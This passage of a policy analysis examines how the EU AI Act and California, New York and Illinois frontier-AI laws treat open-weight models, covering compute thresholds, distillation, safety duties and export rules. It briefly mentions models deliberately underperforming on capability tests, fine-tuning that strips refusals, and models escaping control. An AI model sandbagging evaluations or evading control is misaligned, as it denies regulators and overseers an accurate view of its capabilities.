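| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware, Article 55(1)(d) | No | No | Yes |

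Providers of models with systemic risk have the same duties whether the model is open or closed. For other models, the exemption removes at most three duties. But if an exempt provider from outside the EU has a model that comes to present a systemic risk, the provider's duties in this table increase from three to eleven.

### Older models and the Digital Omnibus

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that providers place on the EU market from that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Moonshot, for instance, released Kimi K2 in July 2025, so it would have until then to publish a training summary for that version. Z.ai gets no such delay for GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026. A regulator therefore has to check a model's release date before concluding from a missing summary that a company is breaking the law.

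The Omnibus did not change Articles 2(12) or 53(2), and it appears not to have changed Article 54(6) or the August 2027 deadline. An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 changes to the Act and concludes that "nothing already in force was rolled back". The recitals that explain the new dates deal with high-risk systems and the marking of AI-generated content, and do not mention general-purpose models. Article 25(4) is the only open-source provision discussed here whose wording clearly changed.

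### The first information requests

The Commission took its first formal enforcement step in late August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to impose fines, when it sent requests for information to AI companies. It probably sent them on 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who is well placed to know because his firm represents providers of general-purpose models.

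An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes commentary by law firms, dates the requests to 29 August instead. That is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) covers that confirmation without giving a sending date, but reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had posted about the requests on LinkedIn the weekend before. Mondaq's date may come from that post, since 29 August was a Saturday.

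Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

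TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying that requests had gone to more than 30 companies "in two main areas". He seems to have been counting both sets of requests together. Mondaq gives the same number for the requests about training summaries, but Regnier's count is better evidence, so the number of companies asked about missing summaries may be lower.

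Regnier called them simple requests for information and declined to name the recipients. But according to Mondaq, a provider of a general-purpose model that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, demand corrections and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU.

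The requests about training summaries matter most for open-source developers because they concern duties that the exemption leaves in place. Some of these developers had complied early. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presented an assessment of five published summaries, mainly from open-source developers. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for the Swiss model Apertus, which received top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any.

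Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that well-funded laboratories can manage what small teams have already done. Their sample supports this, but it is weak evidence of whether open-weight developers comply in general, because it includes only those that had published something. Developers like the Apertus team document their data anyway, so the summary is less of a burden for them than for a company that has kept its sources secret.

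The Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, when Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic, in connection with attacks their models carried out during tests. The number of recipients that develop open-weight models is not public, but some of the Chinese companies probably do, since several of China's leading laboratories publish their models' weights.

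## When an open model loses the EU exemption

An open-source model loses the exemption when it becomes a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the AI Act's class for the most capable models. Its provider then has to meet the duties that the exemption had lifted and the additional duties in Article 55. Kimi K3 doesn't qualify for the exemption because its licence fails the Commission's test, but its provider, Moonshot, still has the additional duties if K3 belongs to this class.

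### The threshold and the duty to notify

Under Article 51, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model as systemic-risk, even if it is below that threshold.

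A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model crosses the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission expects them to estimate their total compute before the main training run begins, since they have to plan and allocate computing resources for it anyway. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute use, because later training also counts.

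The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. The Commission should therefore learn of a very large open model well before anyone can download it. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can fine the provider and designate the model on its own initiative. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the conditions for the class.

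### Estimating training compute

In one of the two methods the Commission describes, a provider can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes an Nvidia H100 chip performs at most 989 trillion operations per second and reaches half of that. At this rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

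Outsiders rarely know these figures, so they tend to use the other method:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor is six because the model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and training takes about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large open models, including K3, use only a fraction of theirs for each token, so the calculations below count only these active parameters. This adapts the formula, but it fits the Commission's general approach of counting the operations that training performs.

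Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Moonshot used less than a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold to train K2. It then trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens to make the model described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). A provider that starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them, so the total for K2.5 is about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Two more rounds of 15 trillion tokens would take it over the threshold.

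The table shows how many tokens it would take to bring four open-weight models to 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 52 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4.1 trillion |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is almost certainly above the training-compute threshold. Because it is a dense model, it reaches the threshold with about a quarter of the tokens that Moonshot used for K2.

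K3 is probably above the threshold too. It would cross with only slightly more training tokens than the first K2. Moonshot used about 30 trillion tokens for K2 and K2.5 combined, and the same number would put K3 at about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot is also unlikely to have cut back on data for K3, since, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it argues that open developers have neglected scaling up pre-training with larger models and more data. But this is an inference from K3's size and Moonshot's earlier models, and confirming it would require K3's actual token count.

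The Commission counts every operation equally, so training at lower numerical precision does not reduce the total. It accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have a model slightly above the threshold.

### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still in training. The Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model exceeds the threshold. Before rejecting them, it must give the provider a chance to respond.

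The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

The best argument for most open developers is that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission makes this comparison at the time of notification, so the standard rises as models improve. The argument would be hard to make for K3 on general ability. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 580 models, scoring 57.1 to the 59.9 of the leader, Claude Fable 5. But the British and American government institutes found K3 well behind the best closed models on cyberattacks, and The Decoder reports that it also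 lags in mathematics. The Act does not specify which abilities decide whether a model is among the most advanced.

GLM-5.2, the next open-weight model in that ranking, scored 51.1. Z.ai would have a better case than Moonshot if GLM-5.2 had crossed the threshold.

A provider cannot use existing or planned safeguards to get its model removed from the systemic-risk class. The Commission reasons that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. Safeguards can help a provider meet its duties under Article 55, but they do not remove those duties. Otherwise, a model could leave the class because of its safeguards, and the provider would then have no duty under Article 55 to maintain them. The rule makes even more sense for open-weight models, because users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

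### The distillation rule

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually more capable. The student's provider can leave out the compute used to train the teacher but must count the compute used to generate the training data, including any outputs it discards, unless the data is publicly accessible.

Suppose a teacher model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 500 billion parameters for every token. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes about 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter. A student model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, including that trillion, takes another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The student's total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold, although training the teacher took five times the threshold. But if the developer kept only one in ten of the teacher's outputs, it would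 have had to generate 10 trillion tokens, and the student's total would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

The rule does not cover copied weights. If the student starts from part of the teacher's weights, the teacher's training compute counts.

The Commission doesn't explain why it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model, but there are practical reasons to do so. A developer often cannot know how much compute another company used. And if the teacher's compute counted, a model small enough for a phone could fall into the systemic-risk class just because it was distilled from a very large model. But leaving it out means that a distilled model can be much more capable than its counted compute suggests.

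*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot distilled nine of its own models, covering three domains at three levels of reasoning effort, into one. Moonshot apparently does not have to count the compute used to train the nine teacher models.

American officials also claim that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of American models. The Decoder suggests that K3's weaknesses in cyberattacks and mathematics could be a sign of this distillation, but they are weak evidence, since Moonshot may have prioritized other skills. If the claim is true, Moonshot can leave the compute used to train the American models out of its total, but it would have to estimate the compute they used to answer its requests, without knowing their size. This is unlikely to change K3's classification, because K3's own pre-training probably exceeds the threshold.

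A company that distils its own model may gain less from the rule, because the Commission counts everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. It gives distillation as one reason for this broad definition. If a laboratory distilled its closed flagship into a small open model, the Commission could regard both as one model with systemic risk. A competitor that trained an identical small model on the flagship's outputs would have a separate model below the threshold. It would be odd if the competitor's model kept the exemption while the laboratory's lost it, but the guidelines do not explain how the two rules fit together.

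Capable open models can stay below the threshold even without distillation, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. Moonshot claims that K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If so, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP now is about as capable as one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier, and increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold.

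### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute and the number of registered users, according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. The number of registered users is a poor measure for open-weight models, because people can download and share a model without registering with its developer.

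The provider's additional duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can request a reassessment if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Designation could therefore cover a highly capable distilled model that the compute threshold misses. In early 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Out-Law that DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and that the AI Office could designate models based on their capabilities. Out-Law thought the Commission would very likely consider designating a mainstream product like DeepSeek's, whatever its training compute.

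The Commission's July 2025 guidelines do not name any model that a provider has notified or the Commission has designated. They were published before the duties took effect, so they show little about what has happened since. Providers notify the Commission and do not have to announce it publicly, so a company that has announced nothing may still have notified.

Timing is a serious problem with designating open models, because the additional duties cannot change copies of the weights that people already have. With a closed model, the provider can still add safeguards for every user even if the Commission designates the model months after launch. Moonshot offered K3 through its own services for 11 days before publishing the weights. To impose the duties before that release, the Commission would have had to assess the model's capabilities and reach a decision within those 11 days, unless it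 had started earlier.

### Article 55 after release

Article 55 places four additional duties on providers of models with systemic risk. The table shows how far an open developer can still meet them once the weights are public.

| Duty under Article 55(1) | Can the developer meet it after release? |
|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing | Yes, for its own versions, but it cannot test every version that others make |
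| (b) Assess and mitigate systemic risks | It can keep assessing the risks, but can add safeguards only to new versions and its own services |
| (c) Track, document and report serious incidents | Partly, because it depends on outsiders to tell it about incidents on their machines |
| (d) Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats | It can protect its own systems, but can no longer keep the published weights secret |

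The voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) explains how providers can meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires most of the work before release. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must finalise its risk management framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. Under Measure 7.7, it must normally give the AI Office a report on the model and its risks by the time of release. Measure 4.2 allows it to go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

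Several provisions make that determination harder for open models. Appendix 1.3.3 lists release strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards robust enough for the way the developer distributes the model, which may include withstanding fine-tuning attacks. It also suggests that a developer could initially withhold the weights. Under Appendix 3.3, signatories must test their safeguards against such attacks if their decision to proceed depends on those safeguards. A developer therefore could not justify an open release mainly by showing that the model refuses dangerous requests if a little fine-tuning removes the refusals.

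Measure 3.5 requires signatories to keep monitoring the model after release. It suggests methods such as watching software repositories, known malware and public forums, and collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. The developer of an open model can do all of this without seeing anyone's prompts. If the developer also runs a service with the model, it must monitor the model there too.

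Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model. Publishing the weights can provide some of that access, but the evaluators must also be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards, which the developer may never have released. The monitoring duty ends when the developer retires the model from the market. For an open model, it is unclear whether the developer can end this duty by deleting its download page while copies remain on other sites.

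Under Measure 9.1, signatories are to look for serious incidents in police reports, news stories and social media, and to make it easy for users and modifiers to report problems. Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for the first report to the authorities, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the developer of an open model may meet them even if it learns very late or never does.

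The Code's clearest concession to open models is in Commitment 6, on security. A signatory has to protect a model's weights only until it publishes or securely deletes them. The commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly available weights, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. A strong open release can therefore reduce the security duties of closed developers. After K3's release, for example, closed developers no longer had to meet this commitment for models less capable than K3.

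Özcan and colleagues read the Code as recognising that developers struggle to monitor open models after release, and as encouraging them to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users. This reading captures the Code's emphasis fairly well, but the Code does not excuse open developers from monitoring. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues cited a report that Mistral had committed to the Code, and considered it uncertain how other open-weight developers would respond.

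### Compute or capability

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, criticised the compute threshold in a statement published alongside the *Code of Practice*. They had written the chapter assuming its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, create a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore criteria based on capabilities.

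Regnier described the same problem and also the opposite one, that models like DeepSeek's could reach frontier capabilities below the threshold. No single threshold solves both, because raising it would free more ordinary models from the duties but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. A capability test could in principle address both problems, because it measures what a model can do regardless of its training. The Act allows the Commission to adjust the threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts.

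The main argument for compute is that a provider can estimate it before training begins. It can fully test capabilities only once the model exists, which may be shortly before release. The results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a provider that wanted to avoid the duties would have a reason not to try very hard. A model may even underperform deliberately during tests, and the Code requires evaluators to prepare for this. Users can also improve open models after release through fine-tuning and better tools, so a test on the release date may underestimate what people will eventually do with them.

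A capability test based on the Act's present definition could also miss most open models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and open models usually trail these models by several months. An open model could become much better at cyberattacks than any model that existed when the Act was passed and still not qualify, because closed models had improved too. To cover such a model, the Commission would need to use benchmarks with fixed levels of dangerous ability or designate the model because of its impact.

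It is better to keep compute as an early trigger for notification and use capability tests before release to add models the threshold misses and remove those it wrongly includes. The Act already provides most of the powers for this, but the AI Office needs people to carry out the tests. Bengio and his colleagues recommended 100 staff for the Office's AI safety unit, with pay high enough to compete for technical experts.

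## US state laws that spare most open models without exempting them

California, New York and Illinois have each adopted a law for developers of the largest AI models. Under all three, a developer's duties depend on training compute and revenue, whether or not the weights are public. Open-weight models appear to have stayed below the laws' threshold of 10^26 FLOP so far. The laws follow a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 after a long dispute over its effect on open models, among other things.

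### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training began, developers had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", according to the bill's text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). This meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only those models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

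Open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down copies of a model on other people's computers. Supporters answered that the bill did not require this. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill, explains that a developer would not have had to shut down copies of released weights that other people use, because it does not control them. The bill's wording supports this reading.

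People who build on open models also feared that they would take on a developer's duties. Under the bill, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became a developer only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million on that compute. *Guide to SB 1047*, a long defence of the bill by the blogger thezvi, opens its short version with these cost limits. The compute limit was even looser than the $10 million suggests. Hardly any fine-tuner would have come close to it, since it is about five times what Moonshot used for the entire training of Kimi K2.5.

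The objection was stronger against the original developer's responsibility for modified copies. Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative would cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and it could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. Unlike the shutdown duty, these duties also covered copies outside the developer's control. Since a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, it might have been lawful for a developer to sell access to a dangerous model but not to publish its weights.

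Supporters replied that ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care. The *Summary* adds that courts would often have asked whether the attacker could have caused the same harm without the developer's model. This test would have protected developers whose models add little to what is already available, but not the developer of an open model that was the first to make an attack possible. SB 1047 could have effectively banned the open release of such a model, and whether that was a flaw depends on how dangerous one expects such models to be.

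The bill's definition of a derivative also seems to have contained a drafting error. It included copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out a copy that someone had stripped of its safeguards for a few hundred dollars, the case that worried safety researchers most. The *Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which is probably what the drafters meant.

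### What SB 53 requires

In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating models by size because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California's legislators, quotes the message at length. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as the vetoed bill but much lighter duties, and has applied since 1 January 2026.

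GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines two groups of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the developer's later fine-tuning of an earlier model, but the law does not specify how to count operations when the earlier model came from someone else. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

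Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A model card with this information is enough. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

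A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it reviews these steps when deciding whether to deploy a model. The developer's transparency reports must summarise the results.

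Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it publishes weights in breach of its own framework, though the law does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a harmful first violation, so the maximum for any covered model would have been more than $10 million.

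By September 2025, legislators had removed or changed SB 53's provisions for independent audits from 2030, a $100 million revenue threshold and penalties of up to $10 million, according to the Committee. Descriptions of SB 53 that still mention these are out of date.

### Published weights under SB 53

The law's definition of "deploy" clearly covers open weights, although the law does not mention them. A developer deploys a model by making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Few customers of a closed model can copy or modify it, so these words fit a public download better than an API. The definition excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore send weights to a government institute for testing before publishing a transparency report, but a public download is unlikely to qualify for this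 exclusion.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it protects model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, but this duty covers only "unreleased" weights. For an open model, the duty ends when the weights are published, except for versions the developer holds back. For a closed model it continues, because the weights remain unreleased even when customers can use the model. The Committee's list of the bill's provisions includes the word "unreleased", but its commentary refers only to protecting "model weights". Anyone who relied on the commentary might wrongly conclude that open release conflicts with SB 53.

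Incident reporting has a less obvious gap for open models. One type of critical safety incident is unauthorised access, modification or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury. If someone steals a closed model, alters it and hurts someone with it, the developer must report this. But the MIT licence authorises anyone to modify a model released under it. If someone removes such a model's safeguards and uses it to injure one person, the developer probably has nothing to report, because the harm is far too small to count as catastrophic and nobody lost control of the model.

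Even when an incident counts, the 15 days start only when the developer discovers it, much like the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which partly compensates for this. The law provides no way to recall published weights, and California's rule on revoking licences is in a separate law on labelling AI-generated content.

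### Which open models SB 53 covers

SB 53 probably covers no open-weight model today. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) states that the law does not apply to most open-weight models, because only a few models, all closed, are known or expected to exceed its threshold of 10^26 operations. The paper gives no figures, but the available estimates support this claim. The eight recent open models whose training compute Epoch AI estimated used about a twentieth of the threshold.

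Kimi K3 is larger but very likely also below the threshold. It would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than five times what Moonshot used for K2 and K2.5 combined. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which would have to account for most of the total compute to put K3 over the threshold.

Some open models come from companies far above the revenue line, such as OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, but this makes little difference because most of the duties apply only to a developer's *frontier* models. OpenAI could be a large frontier developer because of its closed models and still owe no transparency report for gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI estimates is well below the threshold. The whistleblower rules are broader, protecting a frontier developer's risk staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe from any of its general-purpose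 models. They would cover a member of OpenAI's risk staff who reported such a danger from gpt-oss.

Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2, is one capable open developer below the $500 million revenue threshold. The company reported 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan, or roughly $43 million, in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. Even a tenfold increase in 2025 would have left it under the threshold.

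If Z.ai's next model crossed the compute threshold but the company stayed below the revenue threshold, it would have to publish the short transparency report, report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. It would not have to assess catastrophic risk before publishing the weights, and it would not face civil penalties for missing reports, because SB 53 authorizes those only against large frontier developers.

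Such a company is plausible. At the speed the European Commission assumes in its example, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million hours on an H100 chip. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that is about $112 million, which a start-up can raise from investors before it has much revenue. A developer that gives its model away may also earn less than a closed competitor, so the revenue threshold is more likely to spare open developers than closed ones of similar ability.

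The compute threshold has a similar effect. Its wording doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but in practice closed developers reach it first. Open developers have needed less compute to reach a given level of ability, partly because they came later and could use better methods. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, a 2023 model, used more than three times as much compute as any of the eight recent open models.

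These laws may not spare most open models for long. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm does not say how many of them will be open, but with that many models, some probably will be.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the original text entirely, so older summaries of the Act are unreliable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how they brought the Act into line with SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

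| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue line for stricter duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Who is covered | Anyone who trains a frontier model, open or closed | The same, except for some academic research | Anyone who trains a frontier model |
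| Independent audits | None | None | Every year, for large frontier developers |

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of "deploy" and also limits the security duty to unreleased weights. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. A New York university could therefore train a very large model for research and publish it without any duties under the Act, but a non-profit laboratory that did the same would have to comply, even if it used a fully open licence.

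New York is stricter than California in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it has happened. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and help pay for the office.

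A company that only runs an open model someone else trained should be safe from the Act's penalty for operating without a disclosure statement. The penalty applies to "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a required statement, and the Act does not define "large frontier model". But only large frontier developers have to file a statement, and a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model.

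### What an auditor could check

SB 315 is the first US law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. The audits check whether a developer complies with its duties. For an open model, most of the evidence would date from before the release. An auditor could check whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its framework, whether it tried to remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning, who approved the release, and how the company protected the weights until then.

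After release, an auditor could still examine how the developer handles incident reports and runs its own hosted service, but not what people do with their copies of the model. If the auditor found that the developer had skipped an important test, the developer could still run it, but the results would mainly help with its next model.

Published weights also make some checks easier. An auditor could confirm that the file people download is the version the developer tested, then repeat the tests on its own computers. Anyone else with enough hardware could do the same, including researchers who doubt the auditor's conclusions. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the access the company gives them.

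Illinois's framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If the projections that Crowell & Moring cites are right, dozens of models will have crossed the threshold by then.

### Neutral thresholds or an express exemption

Because the threshold treats open and closed models alike, the states do not have to define openness. Europe's questions about licence terms do not arise under SB 53, and a company cannot escape the law's duties by calling a restrictive licence open. Open developers can also fulfil nearly all of these duties as easily as closed ones, because the duties are mostly tests and documents that developers complete by release.

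The best argument for an exemption is that it would provide certainty. The thresholds protect open developers only while their models stay small, and no provision accounts for the benefits of open release. A company that plans to build on open models for years might want to know that their developers will keep publishing weights even when training a model takes more than 10^26 FLOP. The revenue threshold does little to protect a small open-model team inside a large corporation, since affiliates' revenue counts.

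An exemption like the EU's would change almost nothing in these states, because a model normally loses it long before reaching 10^26 FLOP. To have any effect, a state exemption would have to exempt the most powerful open models from safety duties, and releasing those models does the most damage if the developer has misjudged the risk. It makes more sense to adjust individual duties that do not suit open models, as California and New York did by limiting the security duty to unreleased weights.

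A stronger criticism of the thresholds is that they leave out too much. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider the views of the open-source community and whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

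The revenue threshold would be a good place to start revising these laws. It makes sense for duties with recurring costs, but less sense for the risk assessment before a frontier model's weights are published. A company that can spend $100 million on training can afford to test the model, and if it publishes the weights, its only chance to test in time is before release.

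## Open weights in US federal policy

Congress could replace the state laws with a single federal one but has not. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan discussion draft from early June 2026 would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws. If Congress overrode SB 53 and its counterparts, the treatment of open models would depend on the federal text. No federal statute yet appears to place general safety duties on model developers, so there is no federal open-source exemption. Federal policy on open weights comes mainly from export controls, executive orders and purchasing rules.

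### Published weights under export law

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations restrict what companies and individuals may send out of the United States, including software and technical information. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country also counts as an export. But the regulations do not apply to most software and information that is "published", meaning the public can get it and share it without restriction. Posting a file on a public website usually counts as publishing it. Because the regulations stop applying once the file is public, a developer generally needs no licence to publish it.

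This test of openness is simpler than the EU's. It depends on whether people may redistribute the file, so an attribution requirement would not matter, but a ban on redistribution might.

The department can narrow the exclusion. In 2020 it made an exception for files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a gun, so those files stay under export control even after someone posts them online. It has not made a similar exception for model weights.

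The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the first export control written specifically for weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for some companies from allied countries. Published weights were exempt at any size. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open model instead.

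*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that this left most open-source development outside the controls. The result could have been strange, because a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India but not to publish them for everyone, including the Chinese military. At the time, though, the exclusion made little difference, because open models were trained with well under 10^26 operations.

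Export controls on published weights would have had problems too. Just Security argues that developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. The loss of open access is a serious objection to any such control. But export law in general does little about domestic misuse, so that objection shows only that the country would need other rules as well.

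The Diffusion Rule's main requirements never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

### The testing framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it.

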